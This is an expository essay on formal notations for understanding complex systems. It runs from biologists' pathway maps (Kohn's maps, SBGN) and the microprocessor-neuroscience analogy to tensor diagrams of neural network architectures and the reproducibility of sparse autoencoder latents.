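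The biologists would first get funding for a large supply of identical working radios. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and see which ones failed. Someone would find a wire whose loss stopped the music, trace it to a long extendable object, and name that object the Most Important Component. A rival would then find a graphite object that some radios needed instead. The two camps would argue until somebody discovered a switch that determined which of the objects mattered. (They are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

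The biologists would end up with a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They could fix the radio if a part had burnt out, because it would look and smell different from the same part in a working radio. They probably couldn't fix it if several parts were badly tuned. The list wouldn't reveal the fault, because a badly tuned part can look the same as a well-tuned one and has the same connections.

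This difficulty is much worse for neural networks, which consist almost entirely of tuned parts. Two networks with identical layers can do different jobs because their weights differ. A list of parts and connections that left out the weights would be the same for both.

Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix the radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language. They can read a stranger's diagram and pick out familiar modules, such as an amplifier. The diagram also gives each part's key values, so they can calculate what the circuit should do. Biologists, by contrast, drew their favourite protein in the middle of the page and joined it to everything else with two-way arrows. He thought biologists understood less as they learned more facts because they lacked a formal language.

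Only the quantitative half of that language helps an engineer fix the badly tuned radio, because it gives values to check the parts against. The engineer also needs the right diagram. Lazebnik admitted that his own radio stayed broken partly because its diagram was lost. Biologists have never had a designer's diagram for a cell.

He expected colleagues to object that cells are too complex for engineering methods, and gave two replies. The first was that a method that fails on a simple radio is unlikely to do better on something more complicated. The second was that complexity depends on the observer, since the inside of the radio would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer. The first reply is a fair criticism of cataloguing parts, but it doesn't show that engineers' methods would work on cells. Engineers cope with the complexity of an aircraft partly because other engineers designed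 it.

Lazebnik responded to people who thought cells were fundamentally different from machines. He recalled that scientists had once assumed only living things could produce substances like urea, and were shocked two centuries ago when a chemist made it from inorganic materials. Others said that biologists knew too little to describe cells formally. He answered that a formal description would help them see what to measure, and that biochemists had discovered enzymes when measured and calculated values disagreed. This last reply is the most persuasive, because it explains how notation could help with discovery. But biochemists could do those calculations because they had laws for reaction rates, which a set of symbols doesn't provide.

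Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, was more doubtful that design and engineering principles would help people understand organisms. Kamoun compared modern biologists to software engineers who successfully hack a system they understand only superficially.

### Kohn's maps

In biologists' drawings, the same arrow could mean different things, which was a problem even for readers who only wanted to know what a colleague meant. *The Process Diagram* (Kitano, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2004) examines a typical drawing of a signalling pathway, a chain of molecules that relays a message through a cell. An arrow from the protein Ras to the protein Raf seemed to mean that Ras activates Raf, but Ras helps Raf move to the cell's outer membrane. An arrow from the protein RSK to another copy of RSK meant that RSK moves into the nucleus. Two more arrows ran from the protein ERK to two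 other proteins, which could be read as ERK splitting into them. Biologists read the arrows correctly because they already knew the proteins.

Kurt Kohn, of the US National Cancer Institute, published a stricter notation, the molecular interaction map, in 1999. The cell-cycle part of his first map has 115 molecules and 203 interactions, according to *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles*. A key links each interaction to a written summary of the published evidence.

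Different line endings stand for different interactions, such as binding and inhibition. A dot on a line represents what the interaction produces, and further lines can start from the dot. Each named molecule normally appears only once, so a reader can trace all its interactions from one place.

The same lines in a molecular interaction map can have three meanings. If a map shows that A binds B and that B binds C, the "explicit" reading allows only the pairs A–B and B–C. The "combinatorial" reading also allows all three molecules to join together, and the "heuristic" reading leaves open whether they can. *Depicting combinatorial complexity with the molecular interaction map notation* (Kohn, Aladjem and colleagues, 2006) requires the mapmaker to state which reading applies. Goodman's rule that a symbol must have one meaning therefore holds only once the reader has that statement.

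A computer can simulate an explicit map, up to a point. If A and B bind reversibly, the amount of the pair AB changes at the rate

d[AB]/dt = k₁[A][B] − k₂[AB]

where the square brackets stand for concentrations. The map supplies the form of this equation, but somebody still has to choose the rate constants k₁ and k₂ and the starting concentrations. Kohn and colleagues warn that constants measured in chemical systems may differ greatly from those inside a crowded cell. So the map leaves out the tuning, and Lazebnik had already complained that Kohn's notation wasn't quantitative.

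### Three languages for one pathway

Kitano and colleagues gave two reasons why few people used Kohn's maps: there was no software for drawing them efficiently, and they didn't show the order of events. In 2005 a group of biochemists, modellers and computer scientists started work on a community standard, the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN). They published the first version in 2009, and both Kohn and Kitano contributed to it. SBGN is free to use, unlike IEC's database. Colour, position and line thickness have no meaning in SBGN.

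SBGN consists of three languages. A process description shows molecules changing from one form into another. An entity relationship map shows how molecules influence one another's behaviour, and an activity flow map shows only which activities stimulate or inhibit which others.

A small piece of the ERK pathway shows why the group wanted more than one. A protein called MEK attaches phosphate groups to ERK at two sites, Y and T, and a compound called U0126 blocks MEK. Written out as text, a process description would contain these steps:

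```
ERK          →  ERK-Y        (MEK catalyses)
ERK          →  ERK-T        (MEK catalyses)
ERK-Y        →  ERK-YT       (MEK catalyses)
ERK-T        →  ERK-YT       (MEK catalyses)
MEK + U0126  →  MEK:U0126
```

An activity flow map of the same pathway needs three boxes and two lines, one for inhibition (⊣) and one for stimulation (→):

```
U0126  ⊣  MEK  →  ERK
```

The activity flow map clearly shows that U0126 reduces ERK's activity, but not how. The same drawing would be correct if U0126 destroyed MEK instead of binding to it. The process description has no line for inhibition, so the reader has to work out that MEK can't act on ERK while attached to U0126.

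Process descriptions also grow quickly. A protein with n sites, each with or without a phosphate group, has 2ⁿ forms, and the diagram needs a separate box for each. Showing every possible addition of a single phosphate takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrows. ERK's two sites give four boxes and four arrows, but ten sites would give 1,024 boxes and 5,120 arrows.

An entity relationship map would show the protein once, with a line to each of its ten sites. The map wouldn't show the order of events. But Le Novère (2009) explains in *The Entity Relationships of SBGN* that the number of relationships doesn't explode, and that each one can represent the conclusion of a single experiment or article.

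The saving depends on treating the relationships as independent. Kohn and colleagues make a similar assumption in the combinatorial reading, where an interaction at one site proceeds regardless of what has happened at the others, unless the mapmaker marks an exception. They used it to redraw a model of early signalling from a growth-factor receptor, in which 25 classes of reaction covered 3,749 individual reactions. The class for receptors joining in pairs contained 600. If the assumption is wrong for that class, a single line on the map could misrepresent hundreds of reactions.

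### Who uses the standard

SBGN's developers hoped that textbooks would use the symbols and high schools would teach them, according to the abstract of the first specification, *Systems Biology Graphical Notation*. Specialists, at least, adopted it. By 2015, Reactome, PANTHER and several other databases offered SBGN maps, and more than 20 programs supported the notation, according to *Metabolomics, Standards, and Metabolic Modeling for Synthetic Biology in Plants*. Research groups also reuse one another's maps. For *Building a modular and multi-cellular virtual twin of the synovial joint*, researchers connected existing SBGN maps of separate cell types into one map of a joint with rheumatoid arthritis.

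Formal rules let software check a diagram. In a process description, a line for catalysis has to end at a process, so a program can flag one that ends at a molecule. *A formal MIM specification and tools for the common exchange* gave Kohn's notation a file format and a validation method after years of informal additions had made it harder to write consistent software. These programs only check whether a map follows the rules, so a map can pass and still show MEK acting on the wrong protein.

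Many mapmakers follow the SBGN standard loosely. *A logic-based diagram of signalling pathways central to macrophage activation* replaced the emerging standard's various arrowheads with a single type because the team found the result easier to read. *Automated inference of Boolean models from molecular interaction maps using CaSQ* (Aghamiri, Singh and colleagues, 2020) tested the software on five published maps, of which only the rheumatoid arthritis map complied with SBGN. Even that map modifies the format, and *RA-map* lists the changes.

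Size is another difficulty, because current disease maps can have thousands of elements. *User-driven development and evaluation of an agentic framework* (Corradi, Djidrovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to answer questions about these maps. Its 25 testers gave the answers a median of 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but complained that the tool sometimes invented references to reactions or failed to find a protein listed under a synonym. It ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, so a better one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The problem with synonyms is partly due to the standard, though, because SBGN specifies the shape that represents a protein but lets the mapmaker choose the protein's name.

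### From a map to behaviour

CaSQ, the software that Aghamiri and colleagues tested, turns a map into a model that a computer can run, in which each molecule is either on or off. If two proteins both activate a third, the map usually doesn't show whether the third needs both or only one. Biologists rarely know which, so CaSQ mostly assumes that one is enough.

The results were mixed. For a map of mast cells, which are part of the immune system, the model reproduced the results of two experiments in which biologists had disabled a protein. For a map of the pathway that includes MEK and ERK, it reproduced three of six known behaviours, got two partly right and missed one. Two of the three successes are a little weaker because the model lacked a protein or a stimulus from the original test.

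In the case the model missed, permanently switching on Ras or Raf should have switched on ERK through the pathway's main route, but it didn't. Aghamiri and colleagues recommend adjusting the rules by hand, which means going back to the experimental data.

### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

Missing data might explain such failures in biology. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided that problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation could run old video games. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to it while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

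"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of the 385 transistors were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading. The transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, which a given game may or may not need as it starts. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. Researchers who remove components from neural networks run the same risk when they name a component after the task that fails without it.

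The other methods were little more informative. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five examples shown had a direct role in setting it. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several "types". Some matched real roles, such as storing a bit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but identifying them doesn't explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

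Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of starting a game. Researchers who study neural networks can often set up a similarly simple task, because they choose the inputs. Jonas and Kording don't claim that brains work like processors, or that better experiments would fail.

The chip's wiring diagram would pass all three tests for a notation for individual transistors, but a reader would have to find the adder among them, as in the earlier example of 160 gates. Jonas and Kording think that people who understand binary numbers well might find an adder if they looked for one. Lazebnik's engineers likewise recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar diagram because they have seen amplifiers before.

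A shared notation makes this kind of recognition easier, but somebody has to know the function first. Biologists had found the 203 interactions in Kohn's cell-cycle map by experiment before Kohn drew them. Standard symbols let biologists share such findings and check drawings with software, but they still needed experiments to learn what an unfamiliar protein did.

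## Exact diagrams of a network's architecture

Unlike cells, neural network architectures are designed by people. An architecture is the layout of a network's layers and the arithmetic that each one performs. Every step of that arithmetic has an exact definition, so it should be possible to draw an architecture as precisely as an electrical circuit, but researchers mostly draw architectures however they like.

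### Forty diagrams and no standard

In *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) sampled 114 papers at random from conferences held between 2016 and 2018, most of them on language processing. They extracted 40 network diagrams and checked each for 24 features of content and 45 of visual form. No two diagrams had the same visual features. Almost all used arrows, but 21 of the 40 gave no dimensions for the data. None used a formal diagram language such as UML, the standard one in software engineering.

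The team compared the diagrams on 45 visual features, so it isn't very surprising that no two matched exactly. The absence of any formal language is more informative. One person did all the coding, and the list of features was fixed in advance, so the team missed some, such as whether a diagram had a key. The team also noted that it hadn't shown the variety to be a problem in itself.

In *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) showed published diagrams to 12 people who worked with neural network systems. Some of the diagrams drew a list of numbers as a set of circles. Two participants thought that four circles meant exactly four numbers, five thought the number of circles was arbitrary, and three couldn't tell. Ten of the 12 commented on the lack of a standard visual language. The participants didn't have the accompanying papers,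 which might have settled the matter, but they still disagreed about a very simple feature of the diagrams.

*Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (2021) notes that neural network diagrams are inconsistent even though the networks themselves are mathematically well formalised.

The paper that introduced the transformer has the same trouble. Abbott (2024), in *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, points out that neither its drawings nor its equations make clear which axis of the data softmax works along. Softmax is the step in attention that turns scores into proportions that sum to one. Suppose the scores are

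```
2  0
2  0
```

If softmax works across each row, both rows become 0.88 and 0.12. If it works down each column, all four numbers become 0.5. A programmer who guessed the wrong direction would have a program that ran without errors but computed the wrong values.

Experienced readers know which one to use, but they can't tell from the drawing. Abbott also mentions that Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without their authors' code and succeeded with only 63.5% of them. Unclear drawings presumably explain only some of the failures.

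### Drawing arithmetic with legs

Physicists already had a suitable notation. In 1971 Roger Penrose published a way of drawing calculations with tensors, which here means arrays of numbers, such as a single number, a list, a table or a stack of tables.

Penrose notation draws a tensor as a node, such as a circle, with one line, or "leg", for each index needed to find a number inside it. A single number has no legs, a list has one for the position, and a table has two, one for the row and one for the column.

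Joining a leg of one tensor to a leg of another means that they share an index. For each value of that index, the reader multiplies the matching entries, and then adds up the products. If a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4), joining their legs gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Any legs left free are the indices of the result, so a reader can see what kind of thing a calculation produces by counting them:

| Drawing | Formula | Result |
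|---|---|---|
| `(a)──i──(b)` | Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ | A number |
| `(x)──i──(W)──j──` | yⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼxᵢ | A list |
| `──i──(A)──j──(B)──k──` | Σⱼ AᵢⱼBⱼₖ | A table |

The middle row is the core of a neural network layer. The list x holds the incoming activations, W holds the weights, and each yⱼ is one neuron's weighted sum before the layer adds the constant and applies the nonlinear function.

As in a circuit diagram, the length and position of the lines have no meaning. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) cites the principle "Only connectivity matters" for string diagrams, a more general family in which wires stand for types of data and boxes for processes. Redrawing one string diagram as another under fixed rules proves that the calculations they represent are equivalent.

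The benefit grows with the size of the calculation. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) gives a formula with ten tensors and thirteen indices. A reader has to match up the letters in the formula one by one, but the drawing has no free legs, so the result must be a single number.

Penrose notation covers only multiplication and addition, which was enough for the quantum physics it was used for. It cannot show a nonlinear function such as ReLU, or even a list being copied for use in two parts of a network, so everyone who has adapted it to neural networks has had to extend it.

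### Three notations for neural networks

To show a nonlinear function, Taylor draws a bubble around part of the diagram. The reader works out everything inside the bubble and then applies the function to the result. With this addition, Taylor drew all of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The legs have definite sizes: up to 1,024 for the position in the text, 50,257 for the vocabulary, 768 for the residual stream, 12 for the attention heads in a layer and 64 for the size of each head.

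Abbott's neural circuit diagrams run from left to right. Each solid wire represents one axis of an array, and a dashed line separates one array from the next. Symbols on the wires stand for operations, and Abbott modelled them on electrical symbols. If a wire passes over a symbol instead of entering it, the operation is applied separately at every position along that axis.

Abbott draws softmax as a triangle and removes the ambiguity about it by having the wire that enters the triangle show the axis along which the numbers will sum to one. A fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output, is a bold letter L. Bold type always means that a component contains learned weights. A small plus sign shows that the layer also adds a constant, which many programmers include although the original transformer paper left it out.

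Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, stays closer to Penrose and matches each drawing to a line of code in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. The layer in the middle row of the table becomes

```
y = einsum('ij,i->j', W, x)
```

The letters before the arrow label the legs of W and x. The letter i labels a leg of each and doesn't appear after the arrow, so the program multiplies and sums over it. The letter j, which remains after the arrow, labels the free leg in the drawing.

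Barbiero used the notation to draw Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights whose developers built it to be interpretable. The matching program has 33 lines. It leaves out batches of inputs and shows one attention head instead of many, but it is short mainly because the weights appear only as names, such as W1 and W2.

A program this explicit is easy to check. Near the end, one line subtracts the part of the stream that the model attributes to concepts, and the next adds it back, so a reader can see that the two lines cancel unless someone changes the concept part in between.

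Barbiero acknowledges that the diagrams are exact for multiplying and summing but need ad hoc additions for nonlinear functions, masks and steps that keep only the largest few values. Drawings of full-size models also quickly become too big for a conference paper, so Barbiero suggests using a coarser diagram for the overview, much as chip designers came to do.

The obvious objection to a new notation is that it is one more thing to learn. Abbott replied that there was no standard for it to compete with. That was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now, because the newer notations differ from one another. For example, Abbott draws the axes over which an operation merely repeats, while Barbiero usually omits them. The newer notations are still a great improvement on the 40 diagrams in the corpus study, because each comes with stated rules.

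### What an exact diagram is good for

In *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and Zardini (2026) gave neural circuit diagrams a full mathematical definition and wrote accompanying software. An engineer describes an architecture once, and the software can draw the diagram or produce a working PyTorch program. They used it to represent the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model developed in China.

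Notation for architecture can therefore pass all three tests. The rules define each mark precisely enough for software to act on them, although nobody seems to have tested the diagrams on a group of trained readers. Each W refers to a particular array in the weights file. The network performs the arithmetic in the diagram on every input, because that arithmetic is its program.

Such diagrams can also support predictions that hold for any weights. A convolution, a common operation in image models, applies the same small set of weights at every position. Abbott and Zardini prove that shifting a convolution's input shifts its output by sliding a symbol through the diagram. In Taylor's drawing of GPT-2, only the attention pattern acts on the leg for position in the text, so no other part of the model can move information between tokens.

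This kind of reasoning is useful to engineers. FlashAttention computes attention much faster on graphics chips than the ordinary method and gives the same result, but it did not appear until five years after the transformer. In earlier work, Abbott and Zardini derived it step by step from diagrams, and they hope that software will eventually find such shortcuts automatically.

### One diagram, two different networks

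A very small network shows what these diagrams leave out. It has two inputs, two outputs and a single table of weights, W, with no constant and no nonlinear function:

```
(x)──i──(W)──j──        yⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼxᵢ
```

Suppose that training has produced one of two results. In the first, W is the identity, which passes each number straight through. In the second, W swaps the two numbers. For the input x = (3, 5), the outputs are:

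| Learned weights | y₁ | y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: W₁₁ = W₂₂ = 1, the rest 0 | 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 | 0 × 3 + 1 × 5 | (3, 5) |
| Swap: W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1, the rest 0 | 0 × 3 + 1 × 5 | 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 | (5, 3) |

The diagram and the line of PyTorch are correct in both cases and specify the operation completely, but neither shows what the network learned. A reader would know from Abbott's bold L that the box contains something learned, but not what it is. Taylor needs to draw only one of GPT-2's 12 layers in detail, because the other 11 have the same structure and differ only in their weights.

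The diagrams leave out the weights deliberately. Abbott and Zardini treat the weights formally as a hidden input to each layer, and say that the "black-box" behaviour of neural networks can be separated from the study of architectures. Leaving out the weights is sensible for someone who wants to build a network or make it run faster, but less helpful for someone who wants to know what a trained model is doing.

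Engineers write a resistor's value beside its symbol, and the four numbers in W could be written the same way. This is impractical for GPT-2, where a single table of weights in an MLP layer has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million.

Even a full printout of the weights can mislead, because networks with different weights can behave identically. If two layers in a row both swap their inputs, the second undoes the first and the output is (3, 5). Two identity layers would give the same output, although every weight would be different. Taylor describes the general version for tensors joined by a leg. Inserting a table of numbers and its inverse between them, then absorbing one into each tensor, changes the entries of both without changing the result.

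Names can be ambiguous in a similar way. Barbiero compares sparse encoders, the family that includes sparse autoencoders, with concept bottlenecks, in which developers train each entry of a list to match a concept that people have labelled in the data. The calculation is identical:

cₖ = σ(Σ_d W_kd z_d)

where z is the list of activations, σ is a nonlinear function and cₖ is the strength of concept k. In a concept bottleneck, the name of concept k was a target during training. In a sparse encoder, somebody chose the name afterwards by looking at what the entry responded to. If a drawing has "striped" written beside entry 12, a reader can't tell from the diagram which of these the name is.

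### Drawing a mechanism that was learned

Tensor notation can also show some of what a network has learned. Taylor follows a convention in which a bare line stands for the identity. If W turns out to be the identity, someone can erase its circle and connect x directly to the output, which shows that the numbers pass through unchanged. A pair of crossed lines could similarly represent the swap. But someone has to look at W before choosing between these drawings.

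Taylor does something similar on a larger scale with the induction circuit, the pair of attention heads that continues a repeated phrase. In the example text, "the quick brown fox" appears once and "the quick brown" appears again later, so the next word should be "fox". Nearly everything in the finished drawing is a bare line or close to it. A reader who knows the notation can follow how "fox" gets from the first phrase to the end of the second.

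To draw this, Taylor had to know what the behaviour was and that it takes two heads in different layers, with the first head's output feeding into the keys of the second. Taylor also had to know that the first head attends one token back, regardless of the text. The four tables of weights that link the heads also had to act together roughly like the identity for the relevant information, so that a token matches itself and little else. The architecture diagram shows none of these facts and would look the same if the heads did something else.

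The drawing also leaves out the MLP layers, the normalisation and the encoding of position. Without them, a two-layer model can be written as a sum of ten terms, one of which is the induction circuit. The drawing explains the model's behaviour only if that term matters much more than the other nine, and Taylor says people need to check this by experiment. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of layers.

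Taylor built this circuit by hand instead of extracting it from a trained model, and warns that circuits in trained models are likely to be messy. When Taylor ran it on six random lists of numbers repeated three times, the circuit attended to the right places. This shows that the mechanism in the drawing would work, but not whether a given model uses it, although other researchers have found heads that behave like this in models of almost every size.

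The missing facts can also come from a model's weights, without experiments on the running model. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks that suit tensor notation unusually well. The MLP layers in these networks multiply inputs together instead of applying a function like ReLU, so a three-legged tensor can describe a whole layer without any bubbles. The node looks the same before and after training, so to find out what a layer had learned, they used eigendecomposition, a standard method for splitting a table of numbers into separate directions, each with its own strength. In networks trained on toy tasks, images and text, they found that a few directions captured structure that people could interpret. They also identified small circuits in a language model from its weights alone.

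## Which parts of a network a symbol could stand for

An architecture diagram can refer to a whole array of weights without ambiguity. A diagram of what a network has learned has to refer to something smaller, such as whatever represents the fact that a text is Python code. A symbol for it could stand for a neuron, a latent, or a subspace (a flat region, such as a plane, that contains many directions). The choice determines whether two people with the same diagram and the same network would identify the same part of that network.

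### Two dictionaries for the same activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a list of activations, h, as

h ≈ Dz

where D is the dictionary, with one column for each latent's direction, and z, the list of the latents' strengths, is nearly all zeros. The standard training objective is then ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, in which the second term is a penalty on the total strength. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the entries of z for free by lengthening the directions.

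Sometimes this objective favours the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network has two dimensions and represents trees along (1, 0) and sidewalks along (0, 1). If every tree in the training data stands beside a sidewalk, and every sidewalk beside a tree, the activations are always (1, 1) or (0, 0). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone in this position inventing the word "sidewalktree". An SAE could do the equivalent:

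| Dictionary | Entries of z for (1, 1) | Squared error | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tree" (1, 0) and "sidewalk" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "Sidewalktree" (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The merged latent reconstructs the data perfectly with one active entry instead of two, and its penalty is lower. The activations cannot reveal the mistake because the two features always occur together. Similarly, an engineer measuring a sealed box at its terminals could not tell whether it held a 1 kΩ and a 2 kΩ resistor in series or a single 3 kΩ resistor.

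The merged latent stops working once some inputs contain a tree without a sidewalk and others a sidewalk without a tree. To describe a tree without a sidewalk, the SAE would need another latent for "no sidewalk", so it would have as many latents as before and longer descriptions. If trees appear without sidewalks but sidewalks never appear without trees, the pair that gives the shortest descriptions is "tree" and "sidewalktree", and the "tree" latent is then inactive whenever there is a sidewalk. The "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short" is an example.

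Even a fixed dictionary can allow more than one set of strengths. An SAE with all three directions could write the activation (1, 2) as 1 × tree + 2 × sidewalk, or as 1.41 × sidewalktree + 1 × sidewalk. Each description is exact and uses two latents. The standard penalty would favour the second, but TopK, the most popular current design, has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so its objective rates the two descriptions equally. A diagram of this activation would include a "tree" symbol under the first description but not the second.

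Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two research groups could therefore agree on every direction in the dictionary and still disagree about which latents are active on a given sentence.

### Training the same dictionary again

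Researchers can measure the problem by training several SAEs on the same activations and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for the language model Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of them.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted two latents as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. Two random directions are unlikely to meet this threshold by chance, because in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream they are almost always close to a right angle.

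On average, a latent from one SAE had about a 75% chance of appearing in another. About 52% of latents appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5% of them. These results are much more encouraging than the 30%, although the SAEs were an eighth of the size and were trained on a different model.

The unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatically generated descriptions more often referred to fragments of words. Removing a batch of stable latents hurt GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A notation that covered only the stable latents would therefore leave out relatively little.

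With more training, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The SAE's design mattered more. When SAEs used the standard penalty instead of TopK, with a similar number of active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable. But those SAEs accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by pooling latents from several SAEs, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly training the resulting dictionary.

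They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents recurred, but an automatic labelling system could still give them descriptions that scored well. Someone who judged the latents by their descriptions alone might have drawn a convincing diagram of a network that had learned nothing.

Although individual unstable latents rarely recurred, as a group they occupied nearly the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to show how this can happen. Eighty features pointed in many different directions, and the SAEs found them almost every time. The other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs tended to find the plane but divided it differently, so a latent for one of these 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

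A symbol could then name the plane, since everyone would find the same one. In GPT-2 itself, however, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59–65%). A symbol for a subspace that large would barely help a reader know where to look. The finding is more useful for explaining why latents disagree, though Gerasimov and colleagues caution that it may not account for every unstable latent.

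### Same direction, different effect

Two latents can point in the same direction and still have different effects, because they may be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired each sampled latent with its closest available match in each of the other four SAEs. Li then removed the latent's contribution from the network, recorded how the output changed, and did the same for its match. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original latent's change. A match that changed the output in the same direction but half as much would only just pass.

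| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

None of the 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so passing by luck was very rare. But pairs with similar directions could still fail. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that Li classed as strong matches failed. A strong match required a cosine above 0.7 for both the directions the latents add and the directions they respond to.

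A formula shows why direction is only part of a match. At the layer where the latents act, the difference between the contributions of two latents, relative to the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree from one image patch to the next, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions nearly coincide (c = 0.95) and the strengths are equal (r = 1), but the activations agree only moderately (ρ = 0.7), the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.67. That is well above the limit of 0.25.

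A missing latent might have been split into several in the other SAE, so Li fitted a weighted combination of all of that SAE's latents to the original. At layer 6, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345, out of 2,560. The SAEs at that layer were the least sparse, with 552 latents active at a time, so sparser ones might have done better. Li tested only image networks, and the shares for language models could be quite different.

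A cautious notation could use symbols only for latents that recur and whose removal has the same effect each time. For any other latent, the diagram would need to name the exact SAE it came from, much as IEC's examples give a manufacturer's type number for some chips.

### Designing an SAE with one answer

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more reproducible by changing their design. One problem was that the entries of z usually can't be negative, so an SAE often needs separate latents for a direction and its opposite. Their version allows negative entries. Another problem was that the simple encoder in most SAEs may not be able to find the best strengths.

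They also wanted the directions that occur together to be distinct enough. Their condition is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ. It has to hold for any strengths given to the latents in two sets that are active on real inputs. In other words, the latents must not cancel one another out. The three directions in the earlier example fail badly, because 1 × tree + 1 × sidewalk − 1.41 × sidewalktree is exactly zero. That cancellation is what allowed two descriptions of the same activation.

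Nelson and colleagues prove that separate training runs will give nearly the same dictionary and the same strengths, apart from the order and sign of the latents, if the reconstruction is good, the data are varied enough and no two latents always occur together. The proof assumes unlimited data. In experiments, their SAEs were more stable than ordinary TopK SAEs and reconstructed the activations more accurately.

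Nelson and colleagues distinguish learning the same latents in every training run from finding a network's true concepts, which nobody can check without already knowing what they are. If trees and sidewalks always occur together, every run might learn a single "sidewalktree" latent. A symbol for that latent would refer to something definite in the SAE but would still combine two features of the network.

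### Dictionaries of different sizes

Someone has to choose an SAE's number of latents as well as its seed. A small dictionary may have a latent for Europe, while a larger one instead has separate latents for France, Spain and so on. Researchers call this feature splitting. If it continued indefinitely, anyone designing a notation would have to choose an arbitrary stopping point.

Leask and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no size of sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives the right list of units. Some latents in a larger SAE represented information that a smaller one had missed, while others were more specific versions of latents the smaller one already had. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggested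 choosing whatever size suits the task.

A notation could include compound latents, since IEC has compound symbols too. But IEC's compound symbols are built from simpler marks that a committee fixed in advance, while the pieces of the Einstein latent depend on the settings of the second SAE.

Peng and colleagues think there may be a right list after all. They assume that each of a network's activations is an exact sum of at most K "atomic" features. They prove that if the data include every combination of K features at varied strengths, no other dictionary gives shorter descriptions of all the activations. Any smaller dictionary that was still exact would sometimes need at least twice as many active features.

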